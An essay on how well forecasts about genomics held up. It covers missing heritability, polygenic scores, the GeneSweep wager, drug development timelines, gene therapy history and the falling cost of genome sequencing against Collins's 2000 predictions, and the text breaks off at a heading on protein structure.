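Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a population that comes from genetic differences. Researchers traditionally estimated it by comparing relatives, especially identical and non-identical twins. For height, the twin estimate is about 80%. The variants that GWAS found explained far less than that, and geneticists called the gap "missing heritability". Because of this gap, Gibson (2012) concluded that it was "simply not the case" that a few dozen variants each explained several per cent of disease risk.

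Height became the test case because it is easy to measure in very large numbers of people.

| Height studies | People | Variants or regions found | Variation in height explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three studies, 2008 | Over 50,000 | 54 | About 5% |
| 2010 | Over 180,000 | 180 | About 10% |
| 2022 | 5.4 million | 12,111 | Nearly all of the 40–50% due to common variants |

The figures for the first two rows come from *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* and *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face*. The last row comes from Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*. They described their map as saturated for people of European ancestry but not yet for anyone else. A saturated map contains the vast majority of the genome regions where common variants affect height. On average, each of the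 12,111 variants explains about 0.004% of the variation in height, a thousandth of what each would explain if only ten variants accounted for the same total.

Height is not a disease, and it might be unusual in having so many influences. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covered 34 traits and diseases, including type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and heart disease. It used the complete genomes of 347,630 people of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a large British research database. On average, the genomes accounted for about 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives in the same database. Common variants, those with a frequency of at least 1%, accounted for 68 percentage points, and rarer variants accounted for 20.

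These figures are statistical totals, which researchers can estimate without knowing which variants are responsible. Wainschtein and colleagues also looked for the individual variants, in a slightly larger sample of 452,618 people. The common variants they identified explained only 31% of the common-variant share, and each explained an average of 0.023% of the variation in its trait. By the earlier formula, a study needs about 170,000 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect of that size. The rare-variant share is less certain. For most of the common diseases, they could not distinguish it from zero, and leaving those diseases out may have inflated the average.

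People still disagree about what happened to the rest. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, a geneticist's blog post, argues that much of it never existed. Relatives share surroundings as well as genes, so comparing them can overstate heritability. The post cites two studies that largely avoid this problem by using the random differences in what children inherit from the same parents. Both found an average heritability of about 30% across traits, compared with the 50–60% typically found in twin studies. *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing Heritability Debate* observes that partisans on both sides think the whole-genome study settled the matter, but they disagree about what the answer is.

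The dispute hardly changes the verdict on the old hypothesis, because on either reading common variants account for most of the heritability found in the genomes. The hypothesis was therefore right that the variants are common, but it was badly wrong that there are only a few, which mattered because the medical uses depended on a small number.

### What a polygenic score can tell a patient

Even if thousands of variants affect a disease, a test can combine their effects into a polygenic score. The score multiplies the number of copies a person carries of each variant by that variant's estimated effect and adds up the results. Its accuracy is limited because a score built from common variants can't explain more of the variation in disease risk than common variants cause.

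Even an excellent score leaves a lot of uncertainty about an individual. Men's heights have a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, so a score that explained 40% of the variation would reduce the typical error in predicting a man's height to 7 × √0.6, or about 5.4 centimetres. Using his parents' heights would also reduce the error, and measuring them is free.

Suppose that one person in ten develops a certain disease, and that a genetic score explains 10% of the variation in people's underlying susceptibility, which follows a bell curve. Among the tenth of people with the highest scores, about 22% will develop the disease, more than double the average risk. But 78% of this high-risk group will stay healthy, and 78% of all cases will occur outside it, so doctors who relied on the score alone would miss most future cases. A health service could use such a score to decide whom to screen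 earlier or more often, but not to predict whether a particular patient will fall ill.

To justify even the screening, researchers have to show that it improves health. Joyner and Paneth argue that a correlation between a score and a disease is only the first step, and that screeners must then measure missed cases and overdiagnosis in the population they mean to test. They add that for obesity and many other outcomes, genetic predictions often do no better than measurements made with a tape measure and a bathroom scale. Most of the large studies also used people of European descent, and Wainschtein and colleagues say researchers need heritability studies in other groups to judge how accurate the scores are there.

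Despite the doubts, Sturdy notes, the British government still lists evaluating polygenic scores among the purposes of its investment in UK Biobank and other health data.

### The GeneSweep wager

Nobody recorded how many genetic variants each geneticist expected to find behind diabetes, but many of them did estimate a related quantity, the number of human genes.

Ledbetter and Utz, in *Gene Sweepstakes (GeneSweep)*, tell the story for the US genome institute. In May 2000, at a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, the British bioinformatician Ewan Birney went round with a notebook collecting bets. Only genes that code for proteins counted, and a growing list of footnotes dealt with awkward cases. More than 460 people had placed bets by April 2003. James Watson, Eric Lander and Francis Collins were among the bettors, according to Genome Biology's *Who'll sweep the Gene Sweepstake?*

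The Foresight Institute reported that the first 228 bets on the number of human genes averaged 62,598 and ranged from 27,462 to 200,000. In 2003 the organisers estimated the true number at 24,847. Lee Rowen of the Institute for Systems Biology won with 25,947, which was lower than any of those first 228 bets. Later work has reduced the count to about 20,000, so the winning bet was about 30% too high and the average of the first 228 was about three times that number.

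Averaging many opinions works well when people err in different directions. Each bet can be treated as the true number of genes plus an error that everyone shares and a personal error. Averaging 228 bets shrinks the typical personal error by a factor of √228, or about 15, but leaves the shared error unchanged. If personal errors were around 30,000 genes, only about 2,000 would remain in the average. The actual average was almost 38,000 above the 2003 count, so nearly all of that error must have been shared. Because all 228 bets were too high, no weighted average of them could have been right.

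Researchers had long overestimated the number of human genes. In 1990, the prevailing view was that humans had over 100,000, and the director of the National Institutes of Health repeated that figure to Congress in 1992. Then a microscopic roundworm turned out to have about 19,000. Birney recalled that the usual reaction was "We've got to have more than a worm!" He himself bet that humans had 49,551.

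The people who bet low had specific evidence. Hugues Roest-Crollius, a French researcher, had compared human DNA with that of a pufferfish and estimated that humans have roughly 27,000 to a little over 30,000 genes. Rowen had spent a long time sequencing one very large gene, about 1.8 million bases long, and began checking how many others were large. If the average gene was bigger than people thought, the genome had room for fewer of them.

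Most of the bettors could have known about the pufferfish result, because Roest-Crollius presented it at the same meeting, shortly before Birney brought out the notebook. Roest-Crollius remembers that the audience was shaken, and Birney remembers thinking, "This guy's mad!" There was some reason for disbelief, because John Quackenbush of the Institute for Genomic Research published a much higher estimate in the same journal issue as Roest-Crollius. Quackenbush bet on 118,253, though he called that number "guaranteed to be absolutely wrong". Rowen's clue was harder to see because few long unbroken stretches of sequence existed in 2000. The error shrank as the sequence improved, and by 2003 serious estimates had settled at 27,000 to 29,000 genes.

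### Who expected many small effects

The case for polygenic disease was public too. In 1996 Neil Risch and Kathleen Merikangas proposed what became the GWAS because they thought many risk variants had effects too small for family studies to detect. Throughout the 1990s researchers had searched the genomes of affected families for the major genes behind common diseases, but few of their findings could be replicated. Studies of inherited traits in animals had suggested a few large effects at most, a handful of modest ones and a great many small ones, which is close to what the 2007 consortium found. Holtzman and Marteau drew on similar reasoning in 2000.

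*Genome-Wide Association Studies* explains that if a variant with a frequency of 40% caused a disease outright, nearly 40% of people would have the disease. Common variants must therefore have weak effects. This argument doesn't show how many variants are involved, since there could be ten fairly weak ones or ten thousand very weak ones. But it should have made forecasters wary of promising strongly predictive tests.

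Some doubters expected a different problem, that each disease gene would have many different harmful variants instead of one. Pritchard and Cox (2002) warned in *The allelic architecture of human disease genes* that the planned methods would perform very poorly if so. Brown remembered that, as late as 2006, some people expected the consortium's study to fail for this reason, or because it was too ambitious or Britain's population was too varied. The study succeeded, and common variants turned out to matter most. Disagreeing with the majority was therefore not enough to be right, and the accurate forecasters were those who expected a very large number of common variants.

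Researchers had two reasons to favour the idea that common diseases came down to a few genes. First, the variants they already knew about, such as the one in APOE, had strong effects, but this sample was misleading because early methods could detect only strong effects. Second, the methods they could afford worked best if the idea was true. That was a sensible reason to run the studies, which could have produced results quickly and did teach geneticists a great deal, but it was not evidence for when the medical results would arrive.

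## The delay between a genetic finding and a treatment

Even if ten variants had explained most of diabetes, patients would have waited a long time for new drugs. Single-gene diseases have the simplest genetics, yet their treatments still took decades. Researchers identified the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989, and the first drug to correct the faulty protein reached patients in 2012. Biochemists traced sickle cell disease to one changed amino acid in the 1950s, but the first gene therapies for it arrived in 2023.

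### From a variant to a prescription

After a GWAS hit, researchers have to work out which gene in the region matters and whether too much or too little of its activity causes the disease. Then they need a target, usually a protein whose activity a drug could change. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* that most proteins are unsuitable for conventional drugs.

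Chemists next look for a molecule that acts on the target and test it in cells and animals. Drugs that work in these tests often fail in people. According to *Advancing drug discovery using the power of the human genome*, a 2021 review, every drug that enters human trials has already worked in laboratory models of the disease, yet 51% of the phase II trials held between 2005 and 2015 missed their main goal.

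Human trials have three phases. Phase I tests safety and dosage in a few dozen people and usually lasts several months. Phase II gives the first good evidence of whether the drug works, in up to a few hundred patients, and can take two years. Phase III compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group and takes one to four years. Regulators then need most of a year to review the results. After approval, insurers or health services must agree to pay, and doctors have to learn when to prescribe the drug.

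About 10% of the programmes that enter human trials end in approval. Minikel and colleagues counted pairs of drug targets and diseases, of which 13,022 reached phase I, 7,223 reached phase II and 2,184 reached phase III. The number falls most steeply between phases II and III, as researchers find out whether the drug works. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales*, a 2026 review, attributes about half of drug failures to lack of efficacy and a quarter to lack of safety. It puts the usual development time at 10 to 15 years and the cost at more than $2 billion.

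Much of the delay comes before the first trial. For programmes that began with a genetic finding, Minikel and colleagues cite an average of 13 years from the finding to the first trial and 21 years from the finding to approval. *The clinical trials puzzle* counts from the discovery of the target protein and gives a similar total of 22 years, with 16 years to the first trial and 6 more to the first approval.

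The 13-year figure is based on only 14 targets in four brain diseases. *Disease stages and therapeutic hypotheses in two decades of neurodegenerative disease clinical trials* (Mortberg, Vallabh and Minikel, 2022), the source of the figure, found 101 genetic links to those diseases. Trials had tested 16 of them. The average leaves out the untested links, so it understates the wait.

Adding the 21-year average to 2005–2007, when Collins rightly expected the first genes for common illnesses to be found, puts the first resulting drugs between 2026 and 2028, well after the 2020 date he gave for diabetes and hypertension drugs. Nobody had published that average in 2000, but the drug industry already knew that development took more than a decade. The drugs could have arrived by 2020 only if companies had chosen the right targets almost as soon as the genes were found.

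A short gap between a genetic finding and a clinical trial can mean that the drug was already in development. *Temporal trends in evidence supporting novel drug target discovery* (Falaguera, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) describes a GWAS that linked the gene TSLP to asthma in 2011. A phase I trial of an antibody against the TSLP protein began that same year, followed by a phase II trial in 2016 and a phase III trial in 2019. No company can develop an antibody in a few months, so the antibody's makers must have chosen the target on other grounds, and the GWAS later supported their choice.

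### Five steps at 80%

Suppose a forecaster divides the path to a new treatment into five steps: identifying the gene, finding a molecule, completing the trials, winning approval and reaching routine use. She thinks each step is 80% likely to be on time, provided the earlier ones were. The chance that all five are on time is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

By her own estimates, her plan has a one in three chance of succeeding, though she is confident about every step and may feel about as confident in the whole plan. To be 80% sure of the final date, she would have to be about 96% sure of each step.

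Multiplying the probabilities is exact only because each 80% assumes that the earlier steps went well. If she had estimated each step on its own, the answer would depend on what causes the delays. If the causes were unrelated, the chance would still be 33%. If a single cause, such as a shortage of money, delayed either all the steps or none, the chance would be 80%.

Time saved on one step can also make up for time lost on another, but less so in medicine than in many fields. Researchers must follow patients long enough for a drug's effects to show, which limits how much time they can save, while a delay can last indefinitely.

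A forecast that a field will produce a treatment is safer than a forecast that a particular drug will work, because many teams try at once. If each of 20 independent attempts has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But attempts often aren't independent. Mortberg and colleagues counted 23 trials aimed at BACE1, an enzyme implicated in Alzheimer's disease, and no drug that targets it has won approval.

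### What became of 101 promises

Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2003) published the best-known follow-up of medical promises, *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*. They searched six leading basic-science journals, including *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, for articles from 1979 to 1983 that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. They found 101 and checked what had become of each by October 2002.

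| Stage reached by October 2002 | Promises | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Published in a basic-science journal | 101 | – |
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 | 70% |
| Licensed for use | 5 | 26% |
| Used extensively | 1 | 20% |

Multiplying the four shares gives the overall success rate of 1%. A longer follow-up would probably not have raised it much, because promises that had led to no published human study within 10 to 12 years were unlikely to lead to one later. Promises with an industry author reached trials about eight times as fast as the others, with a plausible range of 3 to 19 times.

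In *Materializing research promises* (2004), John Ioannidis, a member of the team, wrote that many researchers would blame the delays on the system that turns discoveries into treatments. He suggested that the promises themselves were often premature, because scientists had studied one or a few biological pathways in diseases that involve dozens or hundreds of genes. If he was right, the delays were partly due to the same oversimplified genetics that undermined the forecasts about common disease, so the delays and the oversimplified genetics shouldn't be counted as fully separate causes.

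In 2008 Contopoulos-Ioannidis and three colleagues worked backward from 32 prominent treatments to the first description of each in a journal or patent. They counted a treatment as prominent if a study published between 1990 and 2004 had claimed it worked and had been cited at least 1,000 times. Science-Based Medicine's *the life cycle of translational research* quotes their main results. The median wait between first description and highly cited study was 24 years, and the middle half of the waits ran from 14 to 44 years. The median was about 17 years for treatments whose benefits later studies did not contradict, and 44 years where later studies contradicted the benefits or found them to be smaller. Some of the contradicted treatments, such as vitamin E, had been available for decades before anyone claimed large benefits for them.

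The 2003 sample shows how rarely promises are fulfilled, but it contains no dated forecasts, so it can't give timing ratios. It also covers only treatment and prevention, not diagnosis, where genomics has done well. The 2008 sample includes only treatments that became famous, so it can't show how often discoveries fail. *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), a blog post on research ethics, argues that counting citations favours common or high-profile diseases, and notes that the sample had no bone marrow transplants, cancer antibodies or genetic tests. Publication of a highly cited study is also a different milestone from routine use.

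Other measurements of the delay differ for similar reasons. *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on time lags in health research and found few that were comparable, because the papers timed different things from different starting points. A forecaster can conclude that the wait is usually more than a decade and often more than two, but no single average is very reliable.

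### Gene therapy from 1990 to 2026

Gene therapy treats a disease by changing the patient's genes, often with a disabled virus that carries a working copy of a gene into cells. In September 1990 doctors at the National Institutes of Health began the first approved trial by treating a four-year-old girl with an inherited immune deficiency. She improved, but she was also taking a drug that supplied the enzyme she lacked, so nobody could tell how much the gene therapy had helped.

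In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a fairly mild inherited liver disorder, died four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with a virus carrying the gene he needed. The virus set off a massive immune reaction. Regulators halted the university's gene therapy trials, and investment in the field fell. Collins drew up his list around this time, after nearly ten years of trials had produced no approved product in the United States.

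The first clear success came in 2000, when French doctors reported that gene therapy had given working immune systems to infants with another inherited deficiency. Several of the children later developed leukaemia because the virus that carried the gene had inserted itself beside a gene that can cause cancer, and researchers had to develop safer viruses. By 2008 researchers had reported benefits in trials for two immune deficiencies and one form of inherited blindness.

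Collins's forecast that gene therapy would succeed for "a few conditions" by 2010 therefore has three possible timing ratios, depending on how success is defined. If success means good results in trials, the ratio is 0.8, because three conditions had met that standard by 2008. If it means American approval, the ratio depends on what counts as gene therapy. The two approvals that GEN listed give 1.9. *Promises Past and Future* (Hilberg, Kleinhout-Vliek and colleagues, 2025) counts Kymriah, a leukaemia treatment made from the patient's own altered immune cells, as the first American approval, in 2017. On that broader definition there were three approvals by the end of 2017, and the ratio is 1.7. An impact forecast should count treatments that ordinary patients can get, which favours the two higher figures. Nine years passed between the good trial results for blindness and the approval of a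 treatment.

Gene editing has moved faster. Researchers first showed in 2012 that they could direct CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA, to a chosen spot. British and American regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, Casgevy, in late 2023. Doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, edit them, give the patient strong drugs to clear the bone marrow and return the edited cells. The edit switches off a gene called BCL11A, which a GWAS had linked to fetal haemoglobin in 2007. The FDA (2026) explains that the edit raises production of fetal haemoglobin, which helps prevent red blood cells from becoming sickle-shaped. The wait from genetic finding to approval was 16 years, about five years less than the average that Minikel and colleagues cite.

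In February 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare, often fatal liver disorder by base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting through both strands. They had designed and made the treatment for his mutation in about six months. They were this fast because they already knew the gene and the mutation, had a proven way to deliver the editor to the liver, and needed permission to treat only one patient. One case is weak evidence of how well the method works, but it shows that the delay can be shorter than the long averages.

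American regulators want to make such treatments easier to repeat. *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies* (Jensen, 2026) describes an October plan for approving therapies that help different subsets of patients with the same disease. Approvals have also become more frequent. In July 2026 the FDA extended Casgevy to children as young as two. In August it approved a gene therapy for a rare glycogen storage disease (Jensen, *Ultragenyx, after setbacks, nabs first gene therapy approval*, 2026), and in September it announced the first treatment of any kind for Sanfilippo syndrome type A, a rare childhood disease (FDA, 2026). BioPharma Dive's *Trendline on Gene Therapy* lists another approval, for a form of hearing loss.

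All of these treatments are for rare conditions, and they still face problems after approval. Hilberg and colleagues describe the treatments' prices as prohibitive and their long-term effects as uncertain. In November 2026 the drug company Novartis confirmed nine reported cases of tumours in patients who had received Zolgensma, its treatment for spinal muscular atrophy (McKenzie, 2026, *Novartis confirms 9 reported cases of tumors in patients treated with Zolgensma*). The reports alone do not show that Zolgensma caused the tumours, but they illustrate why a drug's safety remains uncertain for years after patients start to receive it.

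### Do genetic findings lead to better drugs?

Joyner and Paneth argued in 2019 that GWAS had failed to supply drug companies with new targets. Even the PCSK9 inhibitors, a successful new class of cholesterol drugs, came from studies of rare families.

Minikel and colleagues checked drug programmes listed since 2000 for human genetic evidence linking each drug's target to the disease it was meant to treat. Programmes with such evidence were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase I to the market as those without it. About 7% of the target-disease pairs that entered trials had genetic support. If 10% of all programmes succeed, the success rate would be roughly 23% with genetic support and 9% without, so most supported programmes would still fail.

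The size of a variant's effect made no significant difference to this advantage. A variant may change a gene's activity only slightly, whereas a drug can block the gene's protein almost completely. Researchers can therefore use weak variants to find good drug targets, even though such variants ended the hope of predicting disease from a few genes.

Other researchers have found similar results, with some exceptions. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications*, a 2026 analysis with more genetic data, put the advantage at 2.76. Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, reproduced the original 2.6 but got only about 1.5 when they pooled several public sources of trial data. Part of the drop arises because the pooled data had a much higher overall success rate, 36% instead of 14%, which leaves less room for one group's rate to exceed the other's.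 Kostiuk and colleagues attribute much of the rest to less precise records of which disease each drug was for.

A more serious objection is that most of the genetic support in Minikel and colleagues' data appeared after the drug programmes had begun, so it can't have been the reason for starting them. The comparison shows that genetics can identify good targets, but not that it has produced many drugs. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) tested whether older genetic evidence predicted later approvals, and found that it did for single-gene conditions.

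Falaguera and colleagues examined 433 new targets of drugs approved since 2000 and found that, from about 2015, the main supporting evidence tended to come before approval instead of after it. But only 72 of the targets had support from genetic association studies. Drug companies had also been slow to act on genetic evidence. In Minikel and colleagues' data, 4.8% of active programmes had genetic support, compared with 4.2% of abandoned ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

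Type 2 diabetes shows how few genetic findings lead to a drug. Before 2020, GWAS had linked 217 genes to the disease, and only one was the target of an approved diabetes drug that lacked support from single-gene forms of diabetes. Later studies added 645 genes, two of which were targets of approved drugs. By contrast, 4 of the 19 genes behind the single-gene forms were targets of approved drugs. Patients have benefited, but so far much less than the forecasts of 2000 implied.

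### Overestimating the short term, underestimating the long term

Both of the impacts that Collins forecast for 2010 came late, and so did all four that he forecast for 2020. The saying he called the First Law of Technology implies that his longer-range forecasts should have been too cautious, but only his forecast of the $1,000 genome clearly was, and it concerned a capability rather than an impact.

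The strongest evidence for underestimation is that Collins's list never mentioned genome editing, an omission GEN pointed out. Genome editing became a treatment within 23 years. The critics of GWAS also fit the second half of the saying. They doubted its value because the effects were small, but it has still identified useful drug targets.

The saying may sound wise partly because of how people make forecasts. Suppose someone forecasts one new treatment a year, but none arrives for 15 years and then four arrive every year. The forecast total is too high until year 20 and too low after that. A steady forecast will go wrong in this way for anything that starts late and then moves quickly. But many technologies that start late stay small.

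Long-range forecasts for genetic medicine have also been ambitious. Hilberg and colleagues cite a survey of 1,430 rare-disease researchers who expected genetic therapies to be the standard of care for rare genetic diseases before 2036. Collins expected gene therapies or gene-based drugs for most diseases by 2040. There are more than 6,000 rare genetic disorders, and as of 2023, a little over 100 gene, cell and RNA therapies had been approved, by the most generous count. Even if each of those treated a different disorder, about 170 more disorders would have to become treatable every year to reach half of them by 2040.

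## Sequencing costs, which fell faster than forecast

Collins expected a complete genome to cost less than $1,000 by 2030. Illumina, an American company that makes sequencing machines, announced that price in January 2014, which gives a timing ratio of 0.47.

Collins's exact words are uncertain because the entry comes from GEN's paraphrase, not his slides. The list described the state of the world at the end of each decade, so an entry under 2030 could refer to a price reached at any time in the 2020s. If he meant as early as 2020, the ratio is 0.7. The $1,000 genome came early whether he meant 2020 or 2030.

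### What the price covered

Sequencing a genome cost about $10,000 in 2013, according to Biometric Update's *$1,000 Genome will improve health, lower healthcare costs*. Illumina cut the price with the HiSeq X Ten, a system of many machines running side by side, so only large centres could benefit.

The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which Collins directed when he made the forecast, has tracked costs at the centres it funds since 2001. By its estimates, a genome first cost less than $1,000 in 2019, which would make Collins's ratio 0.63. NHGRI counts labour, chemicals, overheads, initial data processing and the price of the machines spread over three years. It leaves out quality control, identifying a person's variants and working out what they mean. GoldLab Foundation's *The Thousand Dollar Genome* says some people called this missing part "the $1-million interpretation",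 and a doctor can do little with a genome until someone has interpreted it.

The institute's figures are also estimates. It multiplies the current cost of reading a million bases by the number of bases a human-sized genome requires. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, estimates $13.8 million for October 2005. The dog genome, which is similar in size and came out that year, cost about $30 million. The two figures differ because a real project takes months or years, and prices change during that time.

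### From one fragment at a time to millions

Until late 2007, the institute's figures were based on the Sanger method, in which a laboratory copies a fragment of DNA many times using a mixture that includes some chemically altered bases. Copying stops wherever one of these joins the chain, which produces copies of every length, each ending in a dye whose colour identifies its last base. An electric field pulls the copies through a thin tube, shortest first, and a detector reads the colours in order. One pass yields 500 to 600 bases. The estimates assume that a centre reads each position about six times to catch errors, so a human-sized genome needs more than 30 million passes.

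Massively parallel sequencing reads millions of DNA fragments at once. In sequencing by synthesis, the version that came to dominate, the laboratory fixes short fragments to a surface and copies each one in place, creating millions of tiny spots. The machine washes dyed bases over the surface, and the DNA in each spot takes up one base. A camera photographs all the spots, the machine removes the dye, and the cycle starts again. Each round of chemicals and photographs reads one more base of every fragment, so fitting twice as many spots on the surface cuts the cost per base by nearly half.

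The new machines read only 75 to 150 bases of each fragment, so the estimates assume 30 readings of each position instead of six. A computer matches the short pieces to a reference genome, which the Human Genome Project had already paid for. But Jackson Laboratory's *Genomic medicine into the 2020s and beyond* notes that short reads could not cover some regions, including highly repetitive ones.

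| Date | Estimated cost of a genome | Time to halve since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95.3 million | – |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2009 | $70,300 | 4 months |
| October 2011 | $7,700 | 8 months |
| October 2015 | $1,250 | 18 months |
| May 2022 | About $540 | Roughly 5 years |

All of these costs except the last come from Wetterstrand and LoTempio. Their figures per genome and per million bases don't match after 2015, so the 2022 cost is their price per million bases multiplied by 90,000 (3,000 million bases read 30 times).

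### Why a fitted line failed twice

Suppose a forecaster in October 2007 had assumed that costs would go on falling at the same rate. They had halved about every 19.5 months since 2001. Getting from $7.1 million to $1,000 takes 12.8 halvings, and

12.8 × 19.5 months ≈ 250 months

or nearly 21 years, so the $1,000 genome would have arrived in 2028. Collins's date of 2030 is close to this. His forecast would have looked good if the old trend had continued.

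In a 2004 call for grant applications, *Near-Term Technology Development for Genome Sequencing*, the National Institutes of Health reported that most researchers in the field put the realistic lower limit for the Sanger method at about $5 million per genome. Improving that method would therefore not have brought the price down to $1,000. That depended on whether a different method would work, and past Sanger costs contained no information about that.

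Other evidence pointed to the fall in sequencing costs before it appeared in the cost series kept by the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). The institute's centres began reporting their new machines in 2005, and in August 2007 NHGRI's *New Grants Bolster Efforts to Generate Faster* announced that several new technologies had recently gone on sale or would within months. The institute added the new machines to its series only in January 2008, so the fall looks more sudden there than it was. Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost of reading a million bases fell from $397 to $15. The estimated cost of a genome fell only about fivefold, because the new method had to read each position five times as often.

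A forecaster who extrapolated the steep part of the curve would have made the opposite mistake and predicted too fast a decline. Between October 2007 and October 2011, the cost halved about every five months. At that rate, a genome would have cost $1,000 around the end of 2012 and $1 in early 2017. Instead, the decline slowed in 2012. Costs dropped sharply again in 2015, when the centres adopted the HiSeq X Ten, and then fell more slowly than they had under the Sanger method. Weaker competition may be one reason, since Illumina's machines by then produced most of the data, but the cost series can't show this.

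Manufacturers claim much lower prices. GEN reported that MGI, another maker of sequencing machines, claimed a $100 genome for some users in 2020 and later described a robotic system that could produce one for $15. The institute's estimates for 2020 were several times higher than $100. GEN expected a $10 genome by 2030. At the recent rate of decline in the institute's estimates, the price would not reach $10 until about 2050, but MGI's claimed $15 would need to fall by only a third. Scoring the $10 forecast therefore requires choosing which price to use.

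### The ten-year programme

In February 2004 NIH estimated that sequencing a mammal's genome cost $10 million to $50 million, and it set two goals. The first was to cut the cost a hundredfold, to about $100,000, in roughly five years. The second was a $1,000 genome, which NIH thought might take "as much as ten years" (*Revolutionary Genome Sequencing Technologies*, 2004). That October NHGRI (2004) awarded more than $38 million in grants to 11 teams working on the first goal and seven on the second.

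The $100,000 genome arrived on time, so the ratio of actual to forecast time was 1.0. The institute estimated the cost of a genome at $108,000 in July 2009 and $70,000 three months later. The $1,000 genome is harder to score because NIH and Collins forecast it several times, and the result depends on whether we date its arrival by Illumina's announcement or by the institute's own costs.

| Forecast of the $1,000 genome | Due | Ratio if it arrived in 2014 (Illumina) | Ratio if it arrived in 2019 (institute) |
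|---|---|---|---|
| Collins's list, 2000 | 2030 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Collins, 2003 | 2013 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| First grant call, 2004 | 2014 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Repeated grant call, 2006 | 2016 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Collins, 2010 | 2014–2015 | 0.8–1.0 | 1.8–2.3 |

Only the first of these forecasts was clearly too cautious. By 2003, before any of the new machines had affected the cost series, Collins had moved his date about 17 years earlier, telling readers of Global Agenda that the $1,000 genome was one of his institute's "most audacious goals for the next decade". That was more a target than a prediction, but later statements were more clearly predictions. NIH's 2006 call still put the goal about ten years away, and a later NIH call changed this to "five to ten years". In *A genome story* (2010), Collins gave the current cost as $9,500 and expected $1,000 "within the next four or five years".

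NIH's programme got the date roughly right but the method wrong. NIH expected sequencing by synthesis to deliver the $100,000 genome. Its leading example of a technology for the $1,000 genome was the nanopore, a tiny hole used to identify the bases of a single DNA molecule as they pass through. All seven teams funded to pursue the $1,000 genome were working on ways to examine single molecules, and most of the teams used nanopores or similar devices. Illumina reached $1,000 with sequencing by synthesis, which improved far more than NIH had expected.

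NIH also had a stricter aim than Illumina's. It ultimately wanted machines that could assemble a genome for $1,000 without a reference genome. Wetterstrand and LoTempio point out that in 2020 about $1,000 still bought only short reads to match against the reference, and that the longer reads better suited to assembly cost more. By that standard, the goal was taking at least 1.6 times as long as the ten years forecast.

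### The Human Genome Project's own budget

The first estimate of the cost of sequencing the human genome was about $100 million over ten to twenty years. It came from a University of California fund-raising effort in 1984 and a workshop the following year. A 1988 National Academy of Sciences report proposed spending $200 million a year for fifteen years, which became the $3 billion plan.

The Human Genome Project finished two years early and cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, or 90% of its budget. That was 27 times the first estimate of about $100 million, but it also paid for maps, new technology and the genomes of other species. Wetterstrand and LoTempio put the cost of the finished human sequence alone at about $450 million, which is still 4.5 times the first estimate, so the earliest forecasters were much too optimistic about cost.

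The managers also got more money than the original plan assumed, which is partly why the project finished early. In 2003 testimony to Congress, published by NHGRI, Collins credited the recent doubling of NIH's budget with "a dramatic increase in the pace" of the project.

### Why the price forecast did better than the medical ones

The price of a genome is a single number that engineers can measure every few months. If a new chemical or camera fails, they find out within days and try another, whereas a drug company may wait years to learn that a treatment doesn't work.

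Competition helped too. The 11 teams with $100,000 grants included companies and universities with different designs, and only one approach anywhere in the world had to succeed. Illumina's method came from Solexa, which did not win a 2004 grant. Genome Biology (2004) quoted a representative of another group, which had announced its own effort five months before NIH did and hoped the two efforts would "spur innovation faster". A new treatment, by contrast, fails if any step from gene to prescription fails.

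Making sequencing cheaper also didn't require understanding disease. The machines read harmless and deadly variants in the same way, and laboratories could use the machines for research without waiting for clinical trials or for doctors to change their habits.

Sequencing costs fell faster than forecast, but the use of genomes in medicine lagged behind predictions. In November 2000 a newsletter in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's archive predicted that by 2020 a patient's medical record would include a complete genome, which doctors would use to predict responses to drugs. Sequencing was cheap enough by then, but most patients' records contained no genome. HealthDay's *Human Genome Turns 10* reported that in 2010 Collins still expected insurers to pay about five years after genomes became common in medical files. Cheaper sequencing did not determine who would interpret the results or show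 that patients benefited from them.

Collins was too cautious about the price of a genome and too hopeful about medicine, so general optimism can't explain his errors. One possible reason for the difference is that he forecast the price thirty years ahead and most of the medical advances only ten or twenty, and people may be more cautious about distant dates. He also had more reason to promise cures than cheap machines, because Congress and the public were paying for cures.

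His later price forecasts help separate these explanations because they covered ten years or less. They were roughly on time if scored by Illumina's announcement, while his medical forecasts over similar periods were late. If scored by the institute's costs, the price forecasts were also late, with ratios of 1.6 to 2.3 that overlap the medical ones. His 2003 forecast of validated tests for common diseases was late even though it concerned a capability, but unlike the price, that capability depended on human biology. The evidence therefore fits the view that forecasts go wrong when they depend on unknown biology and slow institutions. It gives much less support to a general rule that experts are too cautious about capabilities, since the only clear example here is a price that fell because one new method worked unusually well.

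## What was forecast for protein structure before 2020

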